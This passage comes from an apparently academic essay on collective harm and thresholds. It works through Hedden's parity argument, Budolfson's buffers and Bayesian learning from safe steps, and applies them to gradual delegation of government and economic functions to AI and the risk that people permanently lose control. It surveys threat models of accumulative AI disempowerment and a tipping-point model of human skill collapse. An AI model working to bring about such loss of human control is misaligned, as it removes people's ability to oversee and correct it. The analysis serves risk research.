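The claim about "exactly as … as" can be disputed. The philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested that "larger than" could be defined as "heavier or taller than", which would not be transitive. Person A could be heavier than B, and B taller than C, while C is both heavier and taller than A. Hedden replies that "larger" does not work this way and that standard linguistic accounts of comparison support him, but he admits that the matter is hard to settle.

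### Outcomes on a par

Even if Hedden is right, his argument does not show that any step makes the outcome worse. Two outcomes may not be exactly equally good even though neither is better. Suppose that someone is choosing between a job in philosophy and a job in journalism, and finds neither better. An extra $100 in the philosophy job may well not make it the better one, because the jobs are good in such different ways. If the jobs had been exactly equally good, the $100 would have made the philosophy job better. Philosophers use the term *parity* for this relation, in which neither option is better and the two are not exactly equal.

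Hedden changes the story of the torturers so that each switch alters the kind of pain as well as its intensity. With no switches on, the victim has throbbing pain of intensity 1. One switch changes this to burning pain of intensity 2, a second to throbbing pain of intensity 3, and so on. Hedden stipulates that burning and throbbing pains whose intensities differ by one are on a par. No switch makes the victim worse off than he was one switch earlier, but if enough people flip their switches, he ends up in excruciating pain. This case has no threshold, so Hedden concludes that Kagan was wrong to treat all such problems as triggering cases.

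This kind of parity requires outcomes that differ in more than one respect, with no precise way to weigh those respects against each other. In the original story, only the intensity of a single kind of pain changes, so Hedden thinks parity cannot arise there. Carlson and colleagues reject parity between neighbouring amounts of water for a similar reason. In real problems, outcomes often differ in several respects. A little more carbon in the air makes some people less comfortable and others more comfortable, and gives some animals less food and others more. Hedden therefore accepts that there may be no small increase in emissions that makes the world worse.

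### How the intermediate outcomes cancel

Hedden then shows that an act can do harm even in a case with no threshold. Suppose that *n* people can each perform the act, and let *V(k)* be the value of the outcome if exactly *k* of them do. One of them has no idea how many of the others will act, and she gives each number from 0 to *n* − 1 a probability of 1/*n*.

If *j* others act, the outcome is worth *V(j + 1)* if she acts too and *V(j)* if she does not. Averaging over all the possibilities gives:

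expected value of acting = [V(1) + V(2) + … + V(n)]/n

expected value of refraining = [V(0) + V(1) + … + V(n − 1)]/n

Every value from *V(1)* to *V(n − 1)* appears in both lines, with the same probability. Subtracting the first line from the second therefore removes all of them and leaves:

expected cost of acting = [V(0) − V(n)]/n

The terms cancel as they do in Gibbard's sum, but that sum gave only the total effect of all the acts, while the result here is the expected harm from one person's act, given what she knows. It depends only on what happens if nobody acts and what happens if everybody does.

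In this example, an outcome is worth 100 if none of four people acts and 20 if all four do. The table shows three ways the value can fall from 100 to 20. In each row, the middle columns show how much one person's act lowers the value, depending on how many others act.

| Value with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 people acting | 0 others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
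| Sudden fall: 100, 100, 100, 100, 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Steady fall: 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Uneven: 100, 40, 90, 50, 20 | 60 | −50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The average is (100 − 20)/4 = 20 in every row, even where one of the acts improves matters by 50. A person who thinks the four possibilities are equally likely does not need to know whether the harm comes all at once, gradually or irregularly.

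The result also applies to the burning and throbbing pains. With four switches, someone who flips hers has equal chances of burning 2, throbbing 3, burning 4 and throbbing 5. If she leaves it alone, she has equal chances of throbbing 1, burning 2, throbbing 3 and burning 4. Three of the four possibilities are the same either way, so flipping only replaces a 1 in 4 chance of throbbing 1 with a 1 in 4 chance of throbbing 5. That is plainly worse, and seeing this doesn't require comparing a burning pain with a throbbing one.

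The formula needs numbers, but parity means that no single set of numbers captures how the outcomes compare. Hedden addresses this with *Prospectism*, which permits an act only if at least one set of numbers that respects the definite rankings gives no alternative a higher expected value. Since the outcome in which nobody flips is definitely better than the one in which everybody does, *V(0)* is greater than *V(n)* in every such set. Flipping the switch therefore always has a lower expected value than not flipping it, though the size of the difference varies, so Prospectism forbids it.

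Not everyone accepts Prospectism. Miriam Schoenfield has defended the principle that a person may choose either of two options if she is certain that neither will bring about greater value than the other. Each torturer in the parity case is certain of this, so the principle permits either choice.

Philosophers usually test the two views on a simpler example. Two closed boxes contain prizes that are on a par. A coin toss decided which prize went in which box, and a $5 note lies on top of the left-hand one. Under Prospectism, one must take the left-hand box, because it offers the same chances of the same prizes plus $5. Under Schoenfield's principle, one need not, because whichever way the coin fell, the left-hand prize plus $5 is still no better than the other prize. Hedden admits that it is odd to forbid an act that the agent knows will not make things worse, but notes that the rival theories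 also face serious objections. He concludes only that if Prospectism is right, at least about what it forbids, acting still has a downside even without a sharp threshold.

### What the result assumes

The person must consider every possible number of others equally likely. If she knows that exactly one other person will act, only the table's column for one other matters. Her act then does no harm if the fall is sudden, 20 units of harm if it is steady, and 50 units of good in the uneven case. In the parity case, Hedden accepts that Prospectism permits flipping the switch if she knows exactly how many others will flip theirs. If her knowledge is somewhere between these extremes, the answer depends on how uneven her probabilities are and how much parity there is.

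People have already taken many steps, so nobody deciding about AI today can think every number from zero upwards equally likely. But the same cancellation works over a narrower range. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, and someone is certain that between 400 and 599 of the others will occur, with each number equally likely. The expected harm of her own step is then [V(400) − V(600)]/200. This is equivalent to 40 million lives if the whole loss of control falls within that range and is as bad as the loss of 8 billion lives, and it is zero if the loss of control falls entirely outside the range.

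In Hedden's parity case, flipping a switch can be worse under Prospectism even when a person is unsure only between two neighbouring numbers of other flippers, and even though no switch makes the victim worse off. If she thinks it equally likely that one or two others will flip, the victim's possible pains are throbbing 3 or burning 4 if she flips, and burning 2 or throbbing 3 if she does not. Flipping therefore replaces a half chance of burning 2 with a half chance of burning 4.

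The formula also simplifies delegation by assuming that only the number of acts matters and that one person's choice does not change how likely the others are to act. An army's decision about its weapons and a shop's decision about its stock do not contribute equally to a loss of control. Firms also watch their competitors, so one firm's decision to delegate may make another's more likely.

The two extremes must also be comparable, and the outcome in which everyone acts must be worse. *V(n)* includes all the benefits of delegation, so someone who thinks they outweigh the risk of catastrophe will get a negative cost. Someone who finds the two extremes on a par will get no clear answer.

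Finally, the argument requires a finite number of people. In Hedden's case of infinitely many switches, no chain of single acts leads from heaven to hell. It is also impossible to assign equal probabilities to infinitely many possibilities, because they would add up to either zero or more than one.

### Disempowerment as a trade between goods

It is easy to argue that the options in some decisions to delegate are on a par. Suppose a ministry lets an AI system decide who receives a benefit in one region. Applicants get an answer in a day instead of six weeks, and the system makes fewer arithmetic mistakes. But applicants no longer have an official they can persuade, and after a few years nobody in the regional office knows the rules well enough to question a decision. It may be impossible to say whether the region is better or worse off. If saving the ministry another £100 would not settle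 the question, the two arrangements are probably on a par rather than exactly equal.

Parity could even arise within human control, which Chin and colleagues define as involving both setting goals and achieving them. A government that relies on AI to plan its spending might achieve its goals more reliably, but its ministers might understand fewer possible goals well enough to choose between them. There is no obvious way to weigh one change against the other.

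A thousand steps of this kind could each leave a society on a par with how it was before, but together leave its people permanently unable to steer it. There would then be no threshold, so the triggering argument's claim that one exists would be false. No step would make things worse, so the no-harm claim would be true of every step.

If Prospectism is right, someone who is equally uncertain about all the other steps should still count her own as having an expected harm, even if no single step causes the catastrophe. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, that harm would equal the average share of 800,000 expected deaths.

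However, not every step trades one good for another so evenly. If a power company removes the manual override from its grid software to save an engineer a few minutes a week, hardly anyone would say that the saved time and the lost override are on a par. That step makes the outcome worse than it was one step before, and a single step like it is enough to create a threshold.

The word "permanent" in the definition of catastrophe raises a different difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses it to mean that people have no realistic way back, but "realistic" is vague, and there may be no particular step at which recovery stops being realistic. Chappell would say that the chance of recovery is what matters, and that chance can fall by degrees. If 1,000 steps lower it from 100 percent to zero, they lower it by an average of 0.1 percentage points each, even if there is no sharp line at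 which the loss becomes "permanent".

### When there is no fact about the threshold

*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a 2026 paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, offers a more radical objection. It concerns harms without a sharp cutoff, where it may be *metaphysically indeterminate* whether a given total is harmful, or whether one more contribution plays any causal role. In such cases no fact settles the question, so even someone who knew every fact could not answer it. The paper argues that theories based on expected outcomes struggle to guide people here, and proposes instead that people have reason not to make a harm "more secure".

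The objection is about more than ignorance, because a villager who does not know which fish will cause the crash can still give each fish a probability. If there is no fact about which fish causes it, it is unclear what such a probability would be a probability of. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* similarly distinguishes being unsure which outcome an act will lead to from there being no fact about it, and develops a separate theory of rational choice for the second situation.

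Hedden mentions indeterminacy only briefly, but suggests a response. It could be determinate that a threshold exists but indeterminate where it lies. One can then consider each admissible way of specifying its location, and reject an act that has a lower expected value than some alternative on all of them.

Suppose that, in the example of four people, the value falls from 100 to 20 at either the second act or the third, and there is no fact about which. One of the four thinks it equally likely that zero, one, two or three of the others will act. If the fall comes at the second act, her acting lowers the value by 80 when exactly one other person acts, and otherwise makes no difference. If it comes at the third, her acting lowers the value by 80 only when exactly two others act. Her expected loss from acting is 20 either way, so the indeterminacy doesn't affect her decision.

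The lack of a sharp threshold does affect someone who knows that exactly one other person will act. Her act causes a loss of 80 if the fall comes at the second act and no loss if it comes at the third, and no further evidence could settle which is right. Hedden's rule would not forbid her to act, since her act causes no loss on one way of settling the matter. Expected value is of little help to her, as the 2026 paper argues. The paper also addresses overdetermined harms, in which so many people contribute that the harm would happen without any given person. A company that knows its competitors have already automated their loan desks is more like her than like someone who has no idea what the others will do.

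## Whether every step carries the same chance

Someone deciding about a particular step can rely on the average share only if she has no reason to think her step is more or less likely than the others to reach the threshold. Budolfson thinks people usually do have such a reason, and that it often reduces the expected effect of a single act to almost nothing.

### The T-shirt seller

His example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. The shirts cost so little to make that he prints 20,000 at the start of every month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour as stove fuel. If he sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month, so the threshold is the 18,001st sale, which would cause 5,000 extra T-shirts to be printed.

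If each customer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing those 5,000 shirts, the expected effect of a purchase would be one shirt. But a customer who knows Richard's sales record should put her chance far lower. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95 percent of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt this month is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of one more purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

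Budolfson allows that someone who knew only the average effect might reasonably expect that effect. But people usually have other evidence about how the acts produce it.

Richard's surplus is a *buffer*, slack that absorbs small changes so that most single acts have no effect. Budolfson finds buffers all along the meat supply chain. For example, supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food makers, and ranchers may feed their cattle less when the market is bad. He thinks the reliability of these buffers matters more than their size. A shopper who can be sure of some slack at every stage has almost no chance of changing how many animals farmers raise, just as a voter with good evidence that one candidate is clearly ahead has almost no chance of casting the deciding vote.

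Institutions have buffers too. After a ministry automates its benefits office, some staff may still remember the old rules, courts may still hear appeals, and the legislature may still be able to change the law. While these buffers remain, automating one more decision might make no difference to people's ability to steer their society.

### Do buffers make single acts harmless?

Hedden accepts that buying one of Richard's T-shirts has almost no expected effect, but denies that most real cases are like this. Buffers move thresholds farther apart, so any one act is less likely to reach a threshold, but the effect of reaching it may be correspondingly larger.

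Budolfson doubts that the effect grows enough to compensate. He argues that even if one purchase changed the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change their herd sizes, because they tend to raise as many animals as they can afford. Hedden replies that this is true at most in the short run. Lower profits leave ranchers with less money for the next year's herd, and may lead some to switch to sheep or keep others from starting to raise cattle.

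Hedden's other reply is that someone can know a buffer exists without knowing where the threshold is. Richard's customer knows Richard's usual sales, his print run and the exact number that would make him print more. An ordinary shopper knows nothing comparable about chicken, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds that govern long-run production. He concedes that learning more about the thresholds and about other people's behaviour will usually lower the expected effect of one's own act, except for the rare person who turns out to be right at a threshold.

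Hedden also describes a case in which people could be confident that they are not near a threshold without knowing where it is. Richard might arrange his business so that demand never comes close to making him print more. Hedden sees little reason to expect this of the meat trade, where many producers act independently. A government could try to keep delegation away from a threshold by requiring ministries to keep enough trained staff to take their work back, and to train more as they automate. Officials who knew that the rule worked would have good reason to think their own step was safe.

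McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, agree that a shopper can infer little from slack. Unsold meat might even mean that a supermarket has been ordering too much and is about to cut its order. They distinguish a warehouse that a company refills when it is nearly empty from waste that stays the same however much people buy. The warehouse creates a threshold, but constant waste doesn't change the effect of a purchase. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, illustrate constant waste with two grocery stores. One orders as many chickens as it expects to sell, and the other orders a thousand extra. If expected sales fall by ten, both order ten fewer.

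Isaacs and colleagues also consider the worry that a long supply chain loses the signal from a single purchase. They imagine retailers who send order changes by carrier pigeon and wholesalers who pass them on by skywriting. Each method works only a tenth of the time, so 1 change in 100 reaches the farm. This cuts the expected effect of one purchase by 99 percent, but it cuts the effect of a million purchases by the same proportion. If farms respond to a million purchases, the chain cannot be losing nearly all of the signal. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (Chappell 2021) describes a related mistake, the "chunky fallacy". It consists of treating a system as insensitive to small changes when it responds to large ones and enough small changes add up to a large one.

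The same reasoning applies to buffers such as courts and experienced staff. They might weaken the effect of every step, which would lower the chance that the whole sequence ends in catastrophe. Or they might fully absorb the early steps and then fail, which would leave the risk with the later ones. But if an estimate of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe for the whole sequence already accounts for these buffers, the steps' chances of reaching the threshold must still add up to 10 percent.

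### Stable and unstable behaviour

Richard's customers can be so confident because his sales hardly vary. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell argues that Budolfson's objection depends on this kind of stability. When a social movement is urging people to eat less meat, someone thinking of joining has reason to be unsure how many others will soon do the same, so she should be less certain that the threshold is far away.

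A small doubt about whether sales are stable can greatly change the T-shirt calculation. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that this month is unusual, perhaps because a celebrity has worn one of the shirts, and that sales in an unusual month are equally likely to be any number between 10,000 and 30,000. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy one is then about 1 in 2 million. The expected effect of a purchase is still only 0.0025 of a shirt, but that is about 40,000 times the earlier figure.

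Delegation to AI has no long record of stability. By Rojas's count, the share of GitHub pull requests started by AI agents more than doubled between March and September 2026. If an official is confident that society is far from a threshold because it was far from one last year, they are relying on a much weaker record than Richard's customers have.

Chappell's other reply, in *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020), compares the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to get past a buffer with the number who would be willing to change if morality required it. If too few are willing, they could not get past the buffer even by acting together, and a moral theory is not at fault for excusing each of them from changing. If enough are willing, they could get past it, and Chappell thinks nobody then has good reason to be very confident that the buffer will hold.

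The second half of this argument seems hasty. Thousands of people might be willing to give up chicken if they were convinced that morality required it, even though everyone has good evidence that very few will be convinced this year. The buffer would then very likely hold, although enough people could breach it.

### How far meat production falls

The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated how much total consumption falls when one person gives up some meat, milk or eggs. *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (Tomasik, 2009) reproduces the table from a draft of their book. Giving up a pound of chicken reduces total consumption by an estimated 0.76 pounds. The figures are 0.74 for pork, 0.69 for veal, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk, and giving up one egg reduces consumption by 0.91 eggs. Total consumption falls by less than the amount given up because lower demand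 reduces the price, which leads other people to buy more.

McMullen and Halteman expect a long-run effect close to one chicken for each chicken not bought, because the least profitable farms close when prices fall. They also estimate how often a purchase crosses a threshold. A large American grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year, or roughly 900 a day. They reason that if the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay a shipment by one day, a purchase has close to a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. This estimate cannot settle the dispute with Budolfson, because they infer the probability from the size of the shipment, and he rejects that inference.

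Norwood and Lusk's estimates avoid that problem, but they describe how markets respond to changes in demand that are normally much larger than one purchase. Isaacs and colleagues give two arguments for applying them to a single chicken. The first starts from a million extra purchases spread across the United States over a week. At an effect of 0.76 birds each, these would lead farms to raise about 760,000 more birds. But they would add fewer than three purchases per supermarket, and an average supermarket sells more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if so small a change made the next purchase at a given shop far more effective. If it doesn't, a typical purchase must have about the average effect.

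The second argument starts from people's ignorance of how much chicken everyone else will buy. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that a well-informed shopper expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Production might respond to demand in sudden jumps, but she does not know how close the total is to any of them. They show that the expected effect of one purchase is at least:

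average effect − *b* × *t*

The average effect is 0.76 chickens, and *t*, the probability that the total falls within the most likely range one million chickens wide, is about 0.04. The value of *b*, the most that an extra million purchases could raise production per chicken bought, is set at 2. The formula then gives a lower bound of 0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens. If the shopper could predict the total ten times as precisely, *t* would rise to about 0.38 and the lower bound would fall to about zero, although the real effect might still be large.

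Isaacs and colleagues therefore agree with Budolfson that the original argument does not work in every case. They discuss the philosopher Andrew Chignell's imaginary Kantian Chicken Factory, which sells chicken sandwiches and orders a million chickens every month. It orders fewer only if monthly demand drops below 19.9 million sandwiches, which has not happened in ten years. Even so, they calculate that buying the equivalent of one chicken there leads to more than 0.08 extra chickens. A longer record of stable demand would make the effect smaller.

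*Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls such attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". The argument is still fairly good for the meat market, because economists have data on how production responds to large changes and most shoppers know very little about the thresholds. Delegation has no equivalent of the 0.76, since nobody has observed many societies permanently losing control and measured how the risk rose with each step. An official's ignorance can still be a reason not to assume that her step is safe, but it does not show that the step carries the average share of the risk.

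### Uneven risk over 1,000 steps

In the running example of 1,000 steps, the average step carries 800,000 expected deaths. Suppose society's buffers can certainly absorb the first 900 steps, so none of them can reach the threshold, and the whole 10 percent chance of catastrophe is spread evenly over the last 100. Each of those 100 steps then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the threshold and carries 8 million expected deaths, ten times the average.

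Few people could be certain that the risk is distributed in this way. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the risk is spread evenly over all 1,000 steps or confined to the last 100 should assign 400,000 expected deaths to each of the first 900 steps and 4.4 million to each of the last 100. Each early step still carries half the average share, even though she thinks there is an even chance that it is safe.

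Risk can also vary with the kind of step. Ten of the 1,000 steps might give AI command of an army or control of tax collection, while the other 990 resemble a shop automating its stock orders. If the ten account for 99 percent of the risk, each carries about 79 million expected deaths, and each of the other 990 carries about 8,000. That is a hundredth of the average share, but it would still be a large harm compared with the benefit of slightly faster stock orders.

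These figures divide the risk according to which step would reach the threshold. They don't measure how much the risk would fall if somebody left a step out. McMullen and Halteman point out, much as Norcross did, that an act can help to reach a later threshold. For example, a chicken left on the shelf stays in the shop's inventory and may affect a later order. Buying food differs from voting in this way, because surplus votes don't carry over to the next election.

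Delegation steps add up in a similar way unless people reverse them. If only the number of steps matters, and the other steps will all happen regardless, leaving out step 300 would reduce the total from 1,000 to 999, just as leaving out step 1,000 would. If the risk lies in the last 100 steps, either omission would avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. An early step that cannot reach the threshold itself may therefore still help a later one reach it.

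### Evidence of being early or late

A voter can look at polls and Richard's customer can look at his sales, but an official has no comparable count of how many delegation steps society can withstand. She can still look for evidence of whether society's buffers are weakening.

People can test whether a step is still reversible by undoing it for a while. For a month, a ministry could switch off the system that decides on benefits and have its staff do the work. If the staff pay everyone on time, people can still recover control of that office. If the exercise takes a week to organise one year, a month the next and half a year the year after, control is becoming harder to recover, even if the public has noticed no harm.

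Another piece of evidence is how much a government still needs people, which Kulveit and colleagues emphasise. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages and relies on human soldiers and officials is probably earlier in the sequence than one that does neither.

Testing one office at a time could give results that are too reassuring. Each of twenty ministries might be able to take its work back from AI by borrowing retired staff from the others, even though all twenty could not do so at once. Officials would have to test several ministries at the same time to detect this problem. A failed test would not prove that society is near the threshold, since people might find another way to do the work.

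### What safe steps teach

The fact that nothing has gone wrong so far may mean that the next step is safe, as people often infer, or that the threshold is still ahead and closer than before. How likely each is depends on how confident one was at the start that a threshold existed.

Let *q* be the initial probability that there is a threshold somewhere in a sequence of *N* steps. Suppose that it is equally likely to be at any of them, and that everyone would know at once if a step reached it. After *k* safe steps, the chance that the next step reaches it is:

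(q/N) / (1 − q × k/N)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the threshold is at that step. The bottom is the chance of having come through *k* steps safely. The table gives some results for 1,000 steps.

| Initial chance that a threshold exists | Chance for step 1 | Chance for the next step after 500 safe steps | Chance for the next step after 900 safe steps | Chance that a threshold remains after 900 safe steps |
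|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,100 | 9.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 9,100 | 1.1 percent |

If a threshold certainly exists, 900 safe steps leave 100 places where it could be, so the next step has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching it. If the initial chance that a threshold exists was only 10 percent, the safe steps are mainly evidence that there isn't one, and the chance of ever reaching one drops from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. The chance that the next step reaches it still rises slightly, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9,100, and the step's expected harm rises from 800,000 deaths to about 880,000.

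This result assumes that the threshold is equally likely to be at any step. If people already knew that it could only be among the last 100, they would learn nothing from getting through the first 900 safely. The remaining risk would still be 10 percent, and step 901 would carry 8 million expected deaths. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, Chappell warns against generalising from the first step in a sequence when it is not representative. AI's success at sorting mail and approving small loans is weak evidence about what happens when governments automate their armies.

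Economists reason similarly about climate change. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) simulate a policymaker who learns where a climate threshold lies by observing how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of crossing it raises the optimal carbon tax by a growing amount over time and lowers optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

Liski and Salanié (2026) explain in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* that, in the standard models of this kind, a planner who has seen no catastrophe can be certain that she has not yet crossed the threshold. After each safe step, she rules out the levels she has already tried. Staying at one of those levels is then safe, and only going further carries a risk.

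### When nobody notices the crossing

Liski and Salanié think this picture fits most real cases poorly, because a catastrophe may begin long before anyone sees it. They compare the planner to a skater on ice that gets thinner farther from the shore. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the ice may hold for a while before it breaks. In their model the planner sees only the break, so until it happens she can't tell whether she is still safe or has already caused the crack.

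A similar delay is plausible for delegation. A government might lose the ability to replace its AI systems years before it first tries and fails to do so. Suppose there is a threshold somewhere among the 1,000 steps, and its effects become visible only 200 steps after people cross it. After 900 uneventful steps, they can rule out only the first 700. Of the 300 steps that remain possible, they have already taken 200, so there is a two in three chance that they have crossed the threshold. The chance that the next step crosses it is 1 in 300, rather than the 1 in 100 it would be without the delay.

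If the initial chance of a threshold was 10 percent, the same 900 steps leave about a 2 percent chance that people have already crossed it. The next step then has a chance of about 1 in 9,300.

Liski and Salanié call the probability that past acts have already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy of the past". It falls as time passes without incident, provided people go no further, and is higher after a recent, rapid rise than after an equally large rise long ago. Guillouet and Martimort reach a similar conclusion in *Acting in the Darkness* (2026) by comparing two histories that end at the same level. Survival is good evidence that the tipping point is still ahead if the level rose early and then stayed nearly constant, but it gives "almost no information" if the level rose sharply only recently.

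The speed of delegation therefore affects how much people can learn from it. If a crossing becomes visible only after two years and a country takes 50 steps a year, people don't yet know the effects of the latest 100 steps. At 500 steps a year, that number rises to 1,000.

A high chance of having already crossed the threshold does not necessarily make people more careful. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, the decision-maker stops holding back once she is almost sure she has passed the tipping point. Liski and Salanié find that if pulling back would not reduce the damage, a planner who thinks a catastrophe is probably on its way may as well go further and enjoy the benefits while they last. If pulling back would reduce the damage, she may do best to pull back sharply and go forward again later if nothing happens. Likewise, a society that might already have lost control would have reason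 to reverse some delegation if that could reduce the harm, for example by protecting people's access to food and energy.

The triggering argument, however, counts against a new step only to the extent that the step might still reach a threshold. Suppose that one of 1,000 steps is certain to reach a threshold, with each equally likely to be the one, and that no harm will be visible until after the last step. An official deciding on step 901 has learned nothing from the first 900. There is a 90 percent chance that one of them already reached the threshold, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that hers will.

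## What is known about thresholds in delegation to AI

The probabilities in these examples are assumptions. The evidence that delegation has a threshold consists of a few theoretical accounts, some mathematical models, and experiments on how people's skills change when AI does part of their work. These sources don't all concern the same kind of threshold.

### Three things a threshold could be

Suppose a benefits office has forty employees who can work out a claim by hand. AI takes over more of the work each year, and the office stops replacing people who leave.

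One possibility is a sudden loss of function. If the office needs ten such people to catch the system's mistakes, payments would start to go wrong as soon as only nine were left, and everybody would notice.

Another kind of threshold is a point of no return. Payments continue as normal, but the last employee who could have trained a successor retires, and after that the office cannot take its work back. It may discover this only years later, when it tries to. A catastrophe in the sense used here has to be permanent, so this kind of threshold matters most.

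A threshold could also be a line somebody draws on a smooth decline. Each skilled employee who leaves makes the office slightly worse at checking the system, and an auditor calls the office "dependent" once it has fewer than twenty of them. The departure that takes the number from twenty to nineteen changes the label but does no more damage than the one before it.

A single step can cause all the harm when there is a sudden loss or a point of no return. In a smooth decline, every step does a little harm, like stealing one bean from a plate, so it is misleading to say that a step might be "the one" that sets off the catastrophe.

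There are also intermediate cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that control could deteriorate very steeply without any mathematical jump, and illustrates this with an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, 60 of 1,000 steps can account for 90 percent of the harm while the worst single step accounts for only 2.5 percent, so the decline would look sudden at a coarse scale even though no single step caused most of it.

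### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the best-known account of how small AI harms could reach a threshold. Most writing on the subject has assumed a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

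Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become entry points for criminals. People live with each of these problems until a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

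The "triggering event" in this story is the cyberattack, not a delegation step, but the delegation steps determine whether society survives it. Suppose that a shock is certain to come, that its strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that society can survive a shock of up to 90. If each of 1,000 steps lowers that limit by 0.01, the chance of collapse rises from 10 to 20 percent, and each step adds 1 in 10,000. If collapse would kill 8 billion people, each step again carries 800,000 expected deaths, even though it has no visible effect when taken. A shock of strength 85.004, for example, would cause collapse only if people had taken at least 500 steps.

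Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical thresholds, which she treats as a separate subject. She also leaves open the question of what signs would show that a system is close to one. Her argument therefore helps explain what a threshold would be, but it provides no evidence that delegation has one.

It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But interconnection better explains how far a failure spreads than why nobody could ever repair the damage.

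*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter standard, under which showing that a loss is permanent requires explaining why every realistic way to recover would continue to fail. It is not enough to show that a society has not recovered by some date or that its estimated chance of recovery is low. The office with no one left to train new staff does not meet this standard if it could hire a trainer from another country.

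### A model with a tipping point

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer such an explanation in mathematical form. Their model has two quantities that change over time: *H*, people's capability at a set of tasks, and *D*, the share of those tasks they delegate to AI. Both run from 0 to 1, as does *K*, the capability of the AI, which stays fixed. If everyone delegates to the same degree, the equations are:

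dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation gives the rate at which capability changes. People learn by doing the tasks they have not delegated, at a rate set by *α*, and learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate set by *β*, in proportion to how much they delegate. The small constant *ε*, set at 0.01, allows them to relearn even when they have no skill left.

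The second equation gives the change in delegation. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (*K* greater than *H*) and less when it is worse, and *γ* sets how strongly they respond. The term with *δ* is social pressure to delegate, which grows as delegation becomes more common.

As long as *K* is below 1, a society can settle in either of two stable states. In one, people are fully capable and delegate nothing, since the AI is worse than they are. In the other, they delegate everything and have lost all capability. Each state sustains itself because skilled people have little reason to delegate and so get more practice, while people who delegate a lot lose skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

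A boundary separates the situations that lead to one state from those that lead to the other. Its position depends on both *H* and *D*, and a society exactly at one point on it would not move. The table gives that point, found by solving the equations without the tiny *ε* and with the paper's baseline rates (*α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03, *γ* and *δ* = 0.5).

| AI capability *K* | Human capability at the balance point | Share of tasks delegated at the balance point |
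|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 27 percent |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 9 percent |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 6 percent |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 3 percent |

In a society with human capability of 0.77 and AI capability of 0.50, people gradually take tasks back if they delegate 26 percent of them, but drift towards delegating everything if they delegate 29 percent. The threshold between these levels is a point of no return, though people's skills barely change on the day they cross it.

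If each of 1,000 steps hands over a thousandth of all tasks, the balance point is at about step 270 for an AI of capability 0.50 and about step 90 for one of 0.85. An AI company can therefore move a society closer to the threshold, or past it, by releasing a better model, even if nobody delegates anything more. An official who knew her office was on the safe side last year would have to check again after each release.

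### The figure of 0.85

The paper's main result is that average human capability collapses in simulations when AI capability, *K*, reaches about 0.85. This threshold is a level of AI capability, not a number of steps or a share of tasks. The simulations follow 100 people who start with a capability of about 0.8, delegate about a tenth of their tasks, and respond to each other and to chance over 200 rounds. With *K* below 0.80, average human capability stays above 0.80. It ends at 0.59 when *K* is 0.85, 0.16 when *K* is 0.90, and 0.05 when *K* is 0.95. When Park and colleagues varied the other settings, the steepest part of the fall stayed at values of *K* between about 0.82 and 0.92.

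In the equations, the self-reliant state remains stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues explain that the simulated collapse comes earlier because random fluctuations push people across the boundary. By the equations above, a society that begins with a capability of 0.8 and 10 percent delegation is also already across the boundary when *K* is 0.85. One that began with higher capability and less delegation could stay self-reliant.

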